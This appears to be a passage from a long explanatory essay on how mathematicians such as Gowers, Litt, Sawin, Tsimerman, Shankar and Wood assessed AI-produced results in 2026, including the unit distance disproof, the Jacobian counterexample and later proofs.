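Gowers is right to say he is "speculating wildly", because nobody has written the hint book and so nobody can count the bits. In the original theory, switching programming languages changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters when the strings are long. But the hints for a proof might come to only a few dozen bits, so a different hint book could change which of two proofs counts as harder.

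People can also easily underestimate the hints once they know the answer. There are many ways to generalize Erdős's grid, and most of them don't help. The comparison with Guth and Katz depends on when the expert is working. By 2010, Elekes and Sharir had turned the problem about distances into one about lines, and Zeev Dvir had shown how powerful polynomials were on a related problem. An expert who knew both pieces of work could have skipped some hints that an expert in 1990 would have needed.

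In a fair test, researchers would fix the hint book before anyone knew the proof. They would then give randomly chosen hint sequences of different lengths to experts who had not seen the proof, and record who finished and how long they took. AI models could work from the same hints. The experiment needs a new result that few people have seen, and OpenAI had one for about two weeks in May.

Two results already give rough evidence of how long a hint the models needed. Xiao Ma got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with a small hint, so that model can't have needed a very long one. OpenAI's own model seems to succeed about half the time when given the most computation, so by the logarithmic formula it is missing about one bit.

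### The *Annals* and the forecast

None of this lowered Gowers's opinion of the result. If a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* and the journal had asked him for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He adds that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

A quick opinion is mostly about whether a result is important enough for the journal, so it matters little that Gowers lacks the background to assess the number theory in detail. His verdict also fits with his view that the proof is fairly simple. Mathematicians had wanted the answer for almost eighty years, and it is just as valuable even if three or four good hints might have helped one of them find it.

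Gowers then asks whether AI will still be limited to proofs of low complexity in, say, two years. The only way he can see that happening is if AI, for some fundamental reason, explores the possible hints much less efficiently than people do. He saw no obvious sign of this in the model's chain of thought, although he allows that a lot of thinking might lie behind each written step.

Gowers bet that progress would not level off. He expected AI to soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked. This assumed that models would keep getting cheaper to run, so that a much smaller model could soon do what only a large one could do in 2026. He thought people would struggle to compete with AI even if progress stalled, because proofs that need long hints are also very hard for people to find.

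In a footnote, Gowers points out that solving problems is only part of what mathematicians do. He guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions too. Pach, however, thinks it will be quite some time before AI takes over asking good questions. Daniel Litt similarly distinguishes problems from long research programs, and he also expects AI's impact on those programs to grow before long.

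### August: is it really about counterexamples?

By August, plenty of evidence supported the idea that AI was especially good at finding counterexamples. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included the first example of a non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic object that no finite system can approximate well, and a surprisingly large lower bound for certain Ramsey numbers. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) adds the counterexamples to the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures, and observes that counterexamples had settled nearly all of the most famous problems solved by AI.

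Gowers doubts that counterexamples as such are the explanation, because it is surprisingly hard to say what a counterexample is. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Efim Gluskin showed in 1981 that in every dimension there are two normed spaces (spaces with a notion of length) that differ about as much as possible. Both statements have the form "for every n, certain things exist", yet mathematicians call the first a theorem and the second an example. Proving a theorem can also involve searching for something, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work.

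Expectations also matter. Gowers had once worked on the Ramsey problem, in the direction that turned out to be right, so he had weakly expected a result like the new bound.

His preferred explanation is that language models can draw on a lot of knowledge and make a great many failed attempts. This suits some ways of finding examples, such as going through the standard ones or choosing one at random. Other ways depend on what he calls a "nose", the ability to tell which approaches are making progress and drop the rest. He thought that people still had the better nose. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. These reductions sounded promising at first, but less so after five of them had led to no obvious progress.

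Gowers also said that an AI proof would change his mind if it surprised him as much as the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem. That problem asks how large a set of points in a high-dimensional grid of side three can be if no three lie on a line (with lines allowed to wrap around the edges). The method that solved it was utterly different from anything he had thought of trying, and a flurry of work followed as people learned what it could do. He didn't expect to wait very long for such an AI proof, and The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* rightly objects to summaries of his post that portray him as a sceptic.

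### October: hundreds of results, and most are not counterexamples

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results by an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that almost all came from a single agent working from a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so it made progress on about 9 per cent. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions in special cases. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

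Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372 as counterexamples, or 21 per cent, so it is hard to maintain that AI mathematics consists mostly of counterexamples. The model could still be better at disproving conjectures than at proving them. If only a tenth of the 4,000 conjectures were false, for instance, 21 per cent would be a high share. To find out, one would have to compare the model's success rate on false conjectures with its rate on true ones, and nobody knows which of the 3,600 or so unsolved conjectures are true.

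Gowers's observation was about the most famous results, and the October release made a bigger difference there. Its best-known paper proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously been able to exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with a mathematician's remark that a human would have earned "an instant Fields Medal".

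This proof concerns every zero of the function, so it is the kind of result that Gowers had been relieved not to see in May. But he had feared a major new idea, and a proof doesn't always contain one. Leech and colleagues rate this proof's originality quite low. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The proof may therefore be another result of wide knowledge and persistence, this time on a far more important problem.

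Other papers in the release are harder to describe in this way. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The question was open because nobody could find a suitable way to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, and the model found a proof that doesn't need one.

Roman Sauer writes in Proofs and Prompts that he was stunned to find a favorite trick of his own in two of the solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. Sauer calls both solutions "deeply creative", although the trick had already been published. By Gowers's measure, "use Sauer's trick" would be a short hint with a very high surprise value, the case that Gowers meant his correction to cover. In *The Mathocalypse*,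 Aaronson (2026) goes further and writes of "clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers", but he says that the relevant mathematicians have yet to understand them.

The strongest evidence that the relief was misplaced came on 26 October, when OpenAI's post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that a wave can focus very sharply but only for a short time, so the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment than at the worst one. It implies two other central conjectures of analysis, one of which is the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction.

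Mathematicians had made progress on these questions by hand. Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl settled the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in 2025. The model proved local smoothing in every dimension. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a computer-checked version the next day, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

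People working on local smoothing expected it to be true and had tried to prove it, so the model didn't succeed by looking where a mistaken belief had kept others from looking. According to the same report, the key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary equation that doesn't appear in the original problem. Guth, whose work with Katz was Gowers's example of what AI might not yet be able to do, had proved only a special case with two colleagues. The proof therefore seems unlikely to have come from a lucky search through familiar constructions.

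After October, the idea that AI's advantage lies in counterexamples no longer fits its best results, though AI still finds disproofs. In the same post, OpenAI announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, is false. Gowers's broader explanation, that AI benefits from its knowledge and from the number of attempts it can make, fits the results better because it also applies to proofs. His forecast was more accurate still, since within five months there were many solutions that nobody could easily dismiss as simpler than expected, and the limitation that had comforted him in May had mostly gone.

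A month later AI models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had used the company's models to produce the proof. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, it is 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checkers accepted it. In May Gowers had suggested that AI was perhaps not about to overtake human mathematicians. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will look back on November as the moment when they realised AI had overtaken human mathematicians.

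Gowers's measure is of little use for judging this proof so far. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he called it unreadable. Length alone doesn't make the proof complex in Gowers's sense, since a few good hints might be enough for an expert to find a short version, but nobody can write those hints until somebody understands the argument.

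## Daniel Litt: the first AI result he found exciting in itself

Daniel Litt had thought for months before the disproof that AI would become very good at mathematics, but most of what it had proved didn't excite him. In his part of the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, he calls the disproof "the first example of a result produced autonomously by an AI" that he finds "exciting in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator".

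Two other versions of the remark soon appeared in the press. Lee (2026), in *An AI solution to an 80‑year‑old problem has shocked mathematicians*, quotes him as finding the result "interesting in itself". She gives no source and none can be traced, so she may have misquoted the sentence in the companion paper. Litt also told Scientific American that the disproof was "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". Mathematicians use "unique" to mean "exactly one", so he was saying that this was the only interesting result AI had produced autonomously. Smithsonian magazine reprinted the quotation with a comma after "unique", which makes the word read as ordinary praise.

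The "unique" version, read literally, conflicts with what Litt told Nature for a feature in its 21 May issue, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026). He called an AI solution from April "reasonably interesting". The sentence in the companion paper is the best guide to his view. He wrote it himself, and it fits with the Nature remark, since a result can be reasonably interesting without being exciting.

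### Results as leading indicators

Litt had been looking at AI proofs much as economists look at building permits, which are a leading indicator because the number issued this year helps predict how many houses will go up next year. A model that solves a dull problem now may solve an important one later, so a proof could be worth noticing even if the result itself was not interesting.

The two kinds of value differed widely in a challenge called First Proof. In February 2026 mathematicians published ten research-level questions whose answers they knew but had not published. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved more than half of them within the week allowed, with varying amounts of human help. The solutions added little to mathematics, because the questions had already been solved. Yet in a blog post about the challenge, Litt wrote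 that he thought it very likely that "this technology is bigger than the computer".

In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He gave odds of 3:1, which makes sense only if he thought he had at least a 75 per cent chance of winning. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Only a month earlier he had said on a podcast that current models were at about the level of a contest problem (quoted in Alberto's *The month AI conquered math*, 2026). Litt is judging the bet, and OpenAI's October release will make it hard for him to rule in his own favour.

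Castelvecchi also found that Litt was relatively unimpressed by AI's results and critical of the hype, but thought the sceptics were wrong about its potential. Litt was puzzled that AI wasn't already making big discoveries, given its ability to reason well, work without tiring and draw on more mathematics than any person knows. ThePrint's *AI just solved a problem that’s stumped mathematicians for 80 years* (2026) says that the disproof won Litt over. This is misleading if it suggests that he had doubted AI's future, because he changed his mind only about whether it had produced anything exciting yet.

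After checking the proof, Litt spent much of the following weekend thinking about variants and possible improvements. This supports what he wrote, since he had no need to do it if he only wanted to know how capable the model was. But discrete geometry is far from his own field, and he leaves it to others to say how much the result matters there.

### Erdős problem 1196

The "reasonably interesting" result was the solution of Erdős problem 1196, which Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed in 1966. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers above 1 in which no number divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive, and so is the set of all primes.

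Erdős gave each primitive set a score by adding up 1/(a log a) for every number a in it. For {2, 3, 5} this gives 0.721 + 0.303 + 0.124, or about 1.15, and for all the primes together it gives about 1.64. Erdős conjectured that no primitive set scores higher than the primes, and Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford, proved this in 2022 as part of his doctoral thesis. Problem 1196 is about primitive sets whose numbers are all large. Erdős guessed that the highest possible score for these sets falls towards 1 as the numbers get larger. It can't fall any lower, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors form a primitive set whose score approaches 1 as k grows. Lichtman also worked on this question for years, but got stuck.

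Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on an idle Monday afternoon in April. He used a single prompt and knew nothing of the problem's history. Kevin Barreto, who had solved earlier Erdős problems with him, realised the answer was special and alerted experts.

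Everyone who had worked on the problem had started by translating it into probability. Terence Tao said that they had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model instead kept the problem in its original terms and used the von Mangoldt function, which equals log p at every power of a prime p and zero at all other numbers. Its values at the divisors of any number n add up to log n. For 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute log 2 + log 3 + log 2, which is log 12. The function is a standard tool in the study of primes, but nobody had thought to use it here. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of their tastes and conventions.

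Lichtman said that the model's text was poor and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao shortened the proof and saw other uses for the method, though Tao thought it was too early to judge its long-term significance.

Litt's slides for *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*, a talk he gave that spring, suggest why he thought less of the earlier solutions. He gives Erdős problems as an example of "last-mile" results, where people had already done most of the work, and of a vast increase in "semi-expert attention". A problem that someone competent can solve in an afternoon probably wasn't very hard. But an expert had already given Problem 1196 years of attention, and far more people had given the unit distance problem far more. Litt also warns that it is often unclear how much of a result the AI produced on its own.

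### Why a famous problem can have a short solution

Litt puts the unit distance conjecture in a small group of well-known problems whose eventual solution was a fairly short, clever argument. He names two others, the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture, whose proofs are both short enough to sketch.

The first is a relative of the Kakeya conjecture about needles. It concerns an n-dimensional grid with a prime number q of points along each side, where lines wrap around the edges. In 2008 Zeev Dvir proved that any set containing a whole line in every direction must fill at least a fixed fraction of the grid, however large q is. His proof goes roughly as follows.

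1. A polynomial in n variables of degree at most q − 1 has a certain number of coefficients. If the set has fewer points than that, some such polynomial, not identically zero, equals zero at every point of the set.
2. Each line in the set has q points, so the polynomial has q zeros along it. That is more than its degree allows unless it vanishes along the line altogether.
3. The terms of highest degree must then equal zero in the direction of the line. The set has a line in every direction, so these terms equal zero everywhere, which is impossible for a nonzero polynomial of degree below q.

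On a 5-by-5 grid there are 15 coefficients, so the set must contain at least 15 of the 25 points.

The sensitivity conjecture comes from computer science. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function of n bits is the largest number of bits in any one input that would each reverse the answer if flipped alone. The conjecture was that a function with low sensitivity is also simple by several other standard measures. Earlier work had reduced this to a question about cubes. If you choose more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube, does some chosen corner always have at least √n chosen neighbours?

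Hao Huang proved in 2019 that it does. He took the table of ones and zeros that records which corners are neighbours, and changed some of the ones to minus ones so that the square of the resulting matrix was n times the identity. Half of its eigenvalues are then √n and the other half −√n. If you delete fewer than half the rows and the matching columns, the remaining matrix has an eigenvalue of at least √n, by a standard theorem. No eigenvalue of that matrix can exceed the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has, so some chosen corner has at least √n of them.

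Litt suggests two reasons why such arguments go unfound for so long. People may have fixed on a poor approach or a false belief, or the solution may need ideas from a field that most of them don't know. Problem 1196 is a clear case of a poor approach. The unit distance problem combined a false belief with unfamiliar number theory, as Bloom's four conditions also imply. Dvir was a computer scientist working on a question that mostly analysts had studied. Huang's proof is harder to fit in, because many people working on the problem knew the textbook algebra he used, and it seems nobody had happened to think of the right matrix.

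Litt writes that his explanations, if they are right, should cause mathematicians "some discomfort", because the incentives to specialise "have cost us some high-quality science". But specialisation also produced the towers of fields that the disproof needed, which number theorists had built for their own purposes. The science was lost because the two areas of mathematics had so little to do with each other.

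How much this has set science back depends on how many such problems there are. Litt told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had tried and missed something, but guessed that such cases would turn out to be "not that rare".

### Problems, programs and lists

Litt works in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, and arithmetic geometry, which also studies their solutions in whole numbers or fractions. He says so few people work in these areas that arguably every problem there gets too little attention. That ought to suit AI, but he also thinks the well-known open problems in his field can seldom be solved with a clever argument and usually need new theory.

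Litt considers himself more of a problem-solver, but many of his colleagues work on programs. Unlike a problem, which has a fixed statement and ends with an answer, a program can run for generations. In the Langlands program, for example, mathematicians have been connecting number theory with the study of symmetry since the late 1960s, and they keep producing new definitions and conjectures. You can't ask a model to prove or disprove a program, because much of the work is deciding what to prove.

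Problems can also be collected in lists, and Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from "trawling through entire problem lists", whereas a person chooses a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. OpenAI's model came to the unit distance problem from such a list. Google DeepMind's agent failed on nearly all the Erdős problems it tried, a failure rate that is acceptable for a machine but would make for a poor career as a mathematician.

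Litt hopes this extra attention will help people decide what to work on. A problem that remains unsolved after an AI model has tried it is more likely to need a new idea. But a failed attempt is weak evidence, because the same model can fail on one run and succeed on the next, and a better model may arrive within months.

### Algebraic geometry before the summer

In May Litt wrote that AI's impact on his own areas had been minimal, but he didn't expect this to last long. He had described his earlier view in a talk that spring.

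In one example, Litt and two co-authors were working on a paper about cubic threefolds, which are three-dimensional shapes defined by an equation of degree three. The lines inside such a shape form a surface, and they wanted to know the rank of a certain map attached to that surface, meaning the number of independent outputs the map has. They knew the rank was 50 or 51, but after an hour or two they had failed to rule out 51. They then worked through some examples, guessed a geometric reason and asked Google's Gemini Deep Think to prove or disprove the guess. The model gave an essentially correct proof based on several obscure facts, and the rank was 50.

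Litt calls this kind of help a "luxury good" because the paper didn't need the result. The authors still had to find the geometric reason themselves, and many similar attempts produced dozens of pages of wrong arguments.

Over the winter break, Litt used OpenAI's coding agent to write software that found thousands of examples of a rare kind of geometric object, which helped him and his collaborators formulate conjectures. Six months earlier, he would barely have considered trying. He also raced GPT-5.2 Pro to write out the proofs of two lemmas. He finished first, but the model's proofs were essentially correct, and he liked one of its steps enough to put it in the paper.

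### The Jacobian conjecture

The situation he described in May lasted about two months. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in a short social media post that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* calls the conjecture a very old and well-known problem in algebraic geometry. Alpöge had found the counterexample with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new model.

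The conjecture is about maps that send a point (x, y, z) to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, you can reverse the map in a small region around any point. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, you can reverse the whole map, and the inverse is also given by polynomials.

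Alpöge's post, reproduced in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, gave a map with these three coordinates:

- P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that the determinant is −2 everywhere but that three different points go to the same place. For instance, (−1/2, 2, 36), (1/3, −4, 0) and (1/6, −4, −288) all go to (0, −4, 2), as you can check by hand. You can't reverse such a map, because you can't tell which of the three points you started from.

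Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Litt soon had such a story, and in an interview summarised in Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt*, he explained that the map comes from multiplying simple polynomials.

The numbers P, Q and R determine the cubic polynomial (R/2)T³ + T² + (Q/2)T + P, which is the product of xT + (1 + xy) and a quadratic. Reversing the map means recovering that linear factor from the cubic, but a cubic with three different roots has three linear factors. For the point (0, −4, 2), the cubic is T³ + T² − 2T = T(T − 1)(T + 2), and each of its factors gives one of the three starting points.

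According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, Litt posted at two in the morning that he couldn't stop laughing and called the result incredible. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia was unmoved, arguing that machines are good at checking large numbers of polynomials and that this counterexample, unlike the disproof in May, gave mathematicians almost nothing to build on. The story about cubics counts against his argument, and Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that brute force had found the map.

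It is less clear that Fable found the counterexample autonomously, the word Litt had used in May. Alberto writes that the model worked alone, but the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that it took more than a one-line prompt, and Alpöge has years of experience with computational searches of this kind. However, an OpenAI researcher said an internal version of the company's Codex had found essentially the same counterexample by itself.

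### What Litt said about later results

Litt's explanation of why people had missed the counterexample is close to the one he gave in May. According to Bain Capital Ventures, he said that mathematicians believed the Jacobian conjecture mainly because nobody had refuted it, and that it was isolated from the rest of the subject. He contrasted it with the Riemann hypothesis, which fits into a dense web of verified predictions. He also doubted that mathematicians ever search systematically for flaws in a conjecture. He said they drift towards whatever looks promising, which he compared to the random jittering of a particle, and he expected that the models drifted too, but far more persistently.

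Later results supported his guess that overlooked solutions were "not that rare". Alberto lists three more decades-old conjectures that AI settled in July, one with a proof and two with counterexamples. *Various and Sundry* mentions an AI counterexample to a conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted AI's results into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove and uses of known techniques that experts hadn't thought to try, which are nearly the same as Litt's two explanations from May.

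He was less successful in judging the limits of AI. In the July interview he listed the Riemann hypothesis and the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in his own field, among the questions that need new ideas rather than more attention, and he saw no sign that models could produce such ideas. Four months later Anthropic's models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Nobody yet understands that proof, so Litt may still be right that the problem required a new idea, but if he is, a model produced it.

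The distinction between problems and programs has held up better. *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), the summary of an interview published on 1 September, lists building theories and identifying the right questions among the things models still struggled with. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't test that view, because Bernhard Riemann had already posed it in 1859.

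## Sawin, Tsimerman, Shankar and Wood: could people have found it?

The number theorists who commented on the disproof admired it but disagreed about how hard it was to find. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that she and her colleagues would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked for one and made no progress. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Will Sawin explains why an expert who started with the right approach would have seen no reason to continue. Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought and concluded that AI can have original ideas.

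### Why one field looks as good as another

Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers. The natural way to generalise it is to pick another number field, take all its whole numbers up to some large size, and count the unit distances. Sawin works out what happens if you do this.

The field has to be a CM field, which you can get by adding i to a field whose numbers are all real. As in the grid, a point's partners come from primes that split into mirror-image factors, and each such prime doubles the number of partners. In general these primes are prime ideals of the real field, and the norm of a prime ideal measures its size. The number of points you need is roughly the product of the norms of the primes you use, so you get the most doublings from the fewest points by using every splitting prime with a norm below some limit X.

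The prime number theorem for prime ideals gives every field about X/log X prime ideals of norm below X, once X is large. About half of them split, which gives about X/(2 log X) doublings, and the product of the norms of the split ideals is about e^(X/2). (Sawin writes e^X, a slip that affects only a constant.) If n is e^(X/2), the number of doublings is about log n / log log n. Erdős had the same number, so the bound is again n^(1+c/log log n), and the degree of the field no longer appears in the calculation.

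A small case shows how this happens. For the Gaussian integers, 11 primes below 100 split, from 5 to 97. If you add √2 to the field, 12 prime ideals with norms below 100 split. Ten of them come from 17, 41, 73, 89 and 97, which now supply two each, and the other two, with norms 9 and 25, come from 3 and 5. The primes 13, 29, 37, 53 and 61 no longer supply any below the limit. The Gaussian integers give 11 doublings for about 10^17 points, and the larger field gives 12 for about 4·10^19. Ignoring constant factors, the exponents are 1.195 and 1.184, so the larger field does slightly worse.

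The finer corrections to the prime count do depend on the field, but they oscillate, helping for some values of X and hurting for others, and Sawin sees no apparent reason why one field should behave better than another. If the bound had gradually increased with the degree, an expert would have had an obvious reason to try a sequence of fields of growing degree, but the calculation shows no such increase.

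It has a loophole, though, because it holds the field fixed while X goes to infinity. A rough formula in Terence Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* makes this easier to see. If the primes are all of size about T, the exponent is about 1 + log 2 / log T, whatever the degree of the field. In a fixed field, you can only get more points by using more primes, so T has to grow and the exponent falls towards 1. In fields of growing degree, you can keep the same primes, so T and the exponent stay the same. The formula is optimistic, since it ignores the failure of unique factorisation in these fields, but it shows how fixing the primes helped the model.

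Sawin told Gizmodo that using number fields was not so foreign to what mathematicians had already tried, and that the key step was to let the fields' degree grow. He could see why people had found this hard to think of, but said, "This is not an idea that humans couldn't have come up with."

### Tsimerman turns back

Tsimerman did consider the idea after Boris Alexeev, one of the mathematicians who had extended the list of exact answers to 21 points, suggested looking for a counterexample in a varying family of number fields. He worked on this briefly, using fields of bounded degree, and made no progress. According to Tao, such fields can only recover Erdős's bound, so this version of the idea could not have worked.

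Tsimerman also thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He found it hard to keep any guiding intuition while working through the cases. You have to decide how big the primes should be, how large a region to cut out, whether to multiply many primes together, and how much splitting to require. More splitting gives more unit distances but makes the fields harder to construct.

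The constants in the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues suggest why this is so daunting. In a fixed field, you can ignore any factor that depends only on the field. When the degree 2f grows, these factors become numbers raised to the power f, which can cancel the gain. The proof allows for up to (2.6·10^11)^f ideal classes, and cutting the points out of the lattice loses a further factor of about (2.9·10^6)^f. Choosing between the two factors in each of the f mirror-image pairs gains only 2^f. Someone who tried the construction with a single prime and saw these numbers could reasonably have given up.

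The simplified proof avoids this by using such high powers of the factors that each pair gives about 7.6·10^17 choices. The model instead allowed ℓ primes to have repeated factors in the tower, which makes the losses about e^(cℓ log ℓ) for each unit of f, where c is a constant. The Golod–Shafarevich theorem then allows on the order of ℓ² primes to split, and each contributes a factor of 2. Since ℓ² eventually outgrows any multiple of ℓ log ℓ, the gain exceeds the losses if ℓ is large enough. Alon and colleagues call this "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect, but only carrying out the calculation shows that the gain can exceed the losses.

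Tsimerman warns against looking at a finished proof and declaring it obvious. He finds the construction intimidating even for someone who knows how it works, and says he would accept the paper for any journal without hesitation. He suggests that AI systems may have an edge in this kind of exploration because they can continue past the point where a person gets overwhelmed, though he adds that this is not yet robustly true.

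### Shankar reads the chain of thought

Shankar describes the proof as making two changes to Erdős's approach. The first, fixing the primes and varying the field, is common in arithmetic statistics, where mathematicians may fix a prime and count the fields in which it splits. The second, letting the field's degree grow, is much less common, especially for a problem in a space of fixed dimension such as the plane. Shankar still considers the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious.

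The chain of thought interested Shankar most. A significant majority of it consists of attempts to build a counterexample, even though most mathematicians believed the conjecture. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics. Shankar places the turning point at a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", after which the model worked its way to the proof quite methodically.

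OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* shows that the model moved quickly through its early ideas. It first looked for a loophole in the wording of the conjecture. It then took all subset sums of d unit vectors, which gives 2^d points, each at distance 1 from d others. For n points, that is only log₂ n neighbors per point, fewer than in Erdős's grid, so the model dropped the idea. It also tried roots of unity, powers of (3 + 4i)/5, shifted copies of a grid and patterns from finite fields, usually spending no more than a few paragraphs on each.

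By the ninth page of this very long document, the model had touched on most of the eventual design. It considered a fixed prime that splits completely in fields of ever higher degree, and calculated that the prime 2 would then give almost as many unit distances as there are pairs of points. The known upper bound of n^(4/3) rules this out, so the model concluded that it had overlooked a large loss. It considered whether a tower of fields of bounded complexity would limit that loss, but guessed that the result might be little or no better than Erdős's. It wrote "I do not know a ready-made theorem here" and went on to other ideas.

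Like Tsimerman, the model considered fields of growing degree and moved on after seeing that the losses might cancel the gain, but unlike him, it returned to the idea and finished the calculation. This fits Tsimerman's explanation that AI can keep going for longer.

Shankar goes further, and thinks the model's attempts at a counterexample point to some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition towards constructions. But he was reading a successful run, and a run can only succeed on a false conjecture if it spends enough effort trying to disprove it. Finding out whether the model generally leans towards counterexamples would also require reading the failed runs, which OpenAI has not published.

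Shankar also concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. The main ingredients of the proof came from earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about ideals that fall into the same class, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which chosen primes split. The model's contribution was to apply these to a question about points in the plane, where nobody had used them before. Mathematicians would call that an original idea if a person had it, so Shankar's conclusion seems fair.

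### Wood's counterfactual

Wood is less impressed by the difficulty. She believes that if the same kinds of experts had gathered a month earlier to find a counterexample, and had worked on it for about as long as they spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution, "the mathematicians would have found a counterexample".

She adds that this would never have happened, because without the AI's proof nobody had a particular reason to look for a counterexample or assemble such a group, and the experts might not have agreed to spend their time on it. Her imaginary organiser meets Bloom's four conditions for a human discovery almost in one step, by choosing the problem, the side to take and people with the right training.

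Tsimerman's experience counts against Wood's view. He belonged to the group she has in mind, he was trying to disprove the conjecture, and he had thought of growing degree. But he worked on the problem only briefly, and a colleague who knew the towers well, such as Daniel Litt, might have persuaded him to continue. Someone in the group would still have had to trust the idea enough to work through its drawbacks.

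Someone using Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, later found an easier construction, with n^(1+c/log log log n) unit distances. Its fields come from adding i and the square roots of several medium-sized primes to the rational numbers, so it needs no class field towers. Both the degree of the fields and the number of splitting primes grow. The exponent still tends to 1, but more slowly than Erdős's, and this refutes the sharper form of his conjecture. Reservoir, the package index for the proof checker Lean, lists a computer-checked version of a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge, which also gives up a fixed ε in the exponent so that it can use elementary methods.

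Tao can easily imagine an "alternate timeline" in which people or an AI first found the Mythos construction, as a fairly natural modification of Erdős's, and then improved it with towers. This supports Wood's case, since her experts could have made progress in two smaller steps. But the Mythos construction appeared only after OpenAI's model had shown that growing degree works, and nobody had taken even the first of those steps in eighty years.

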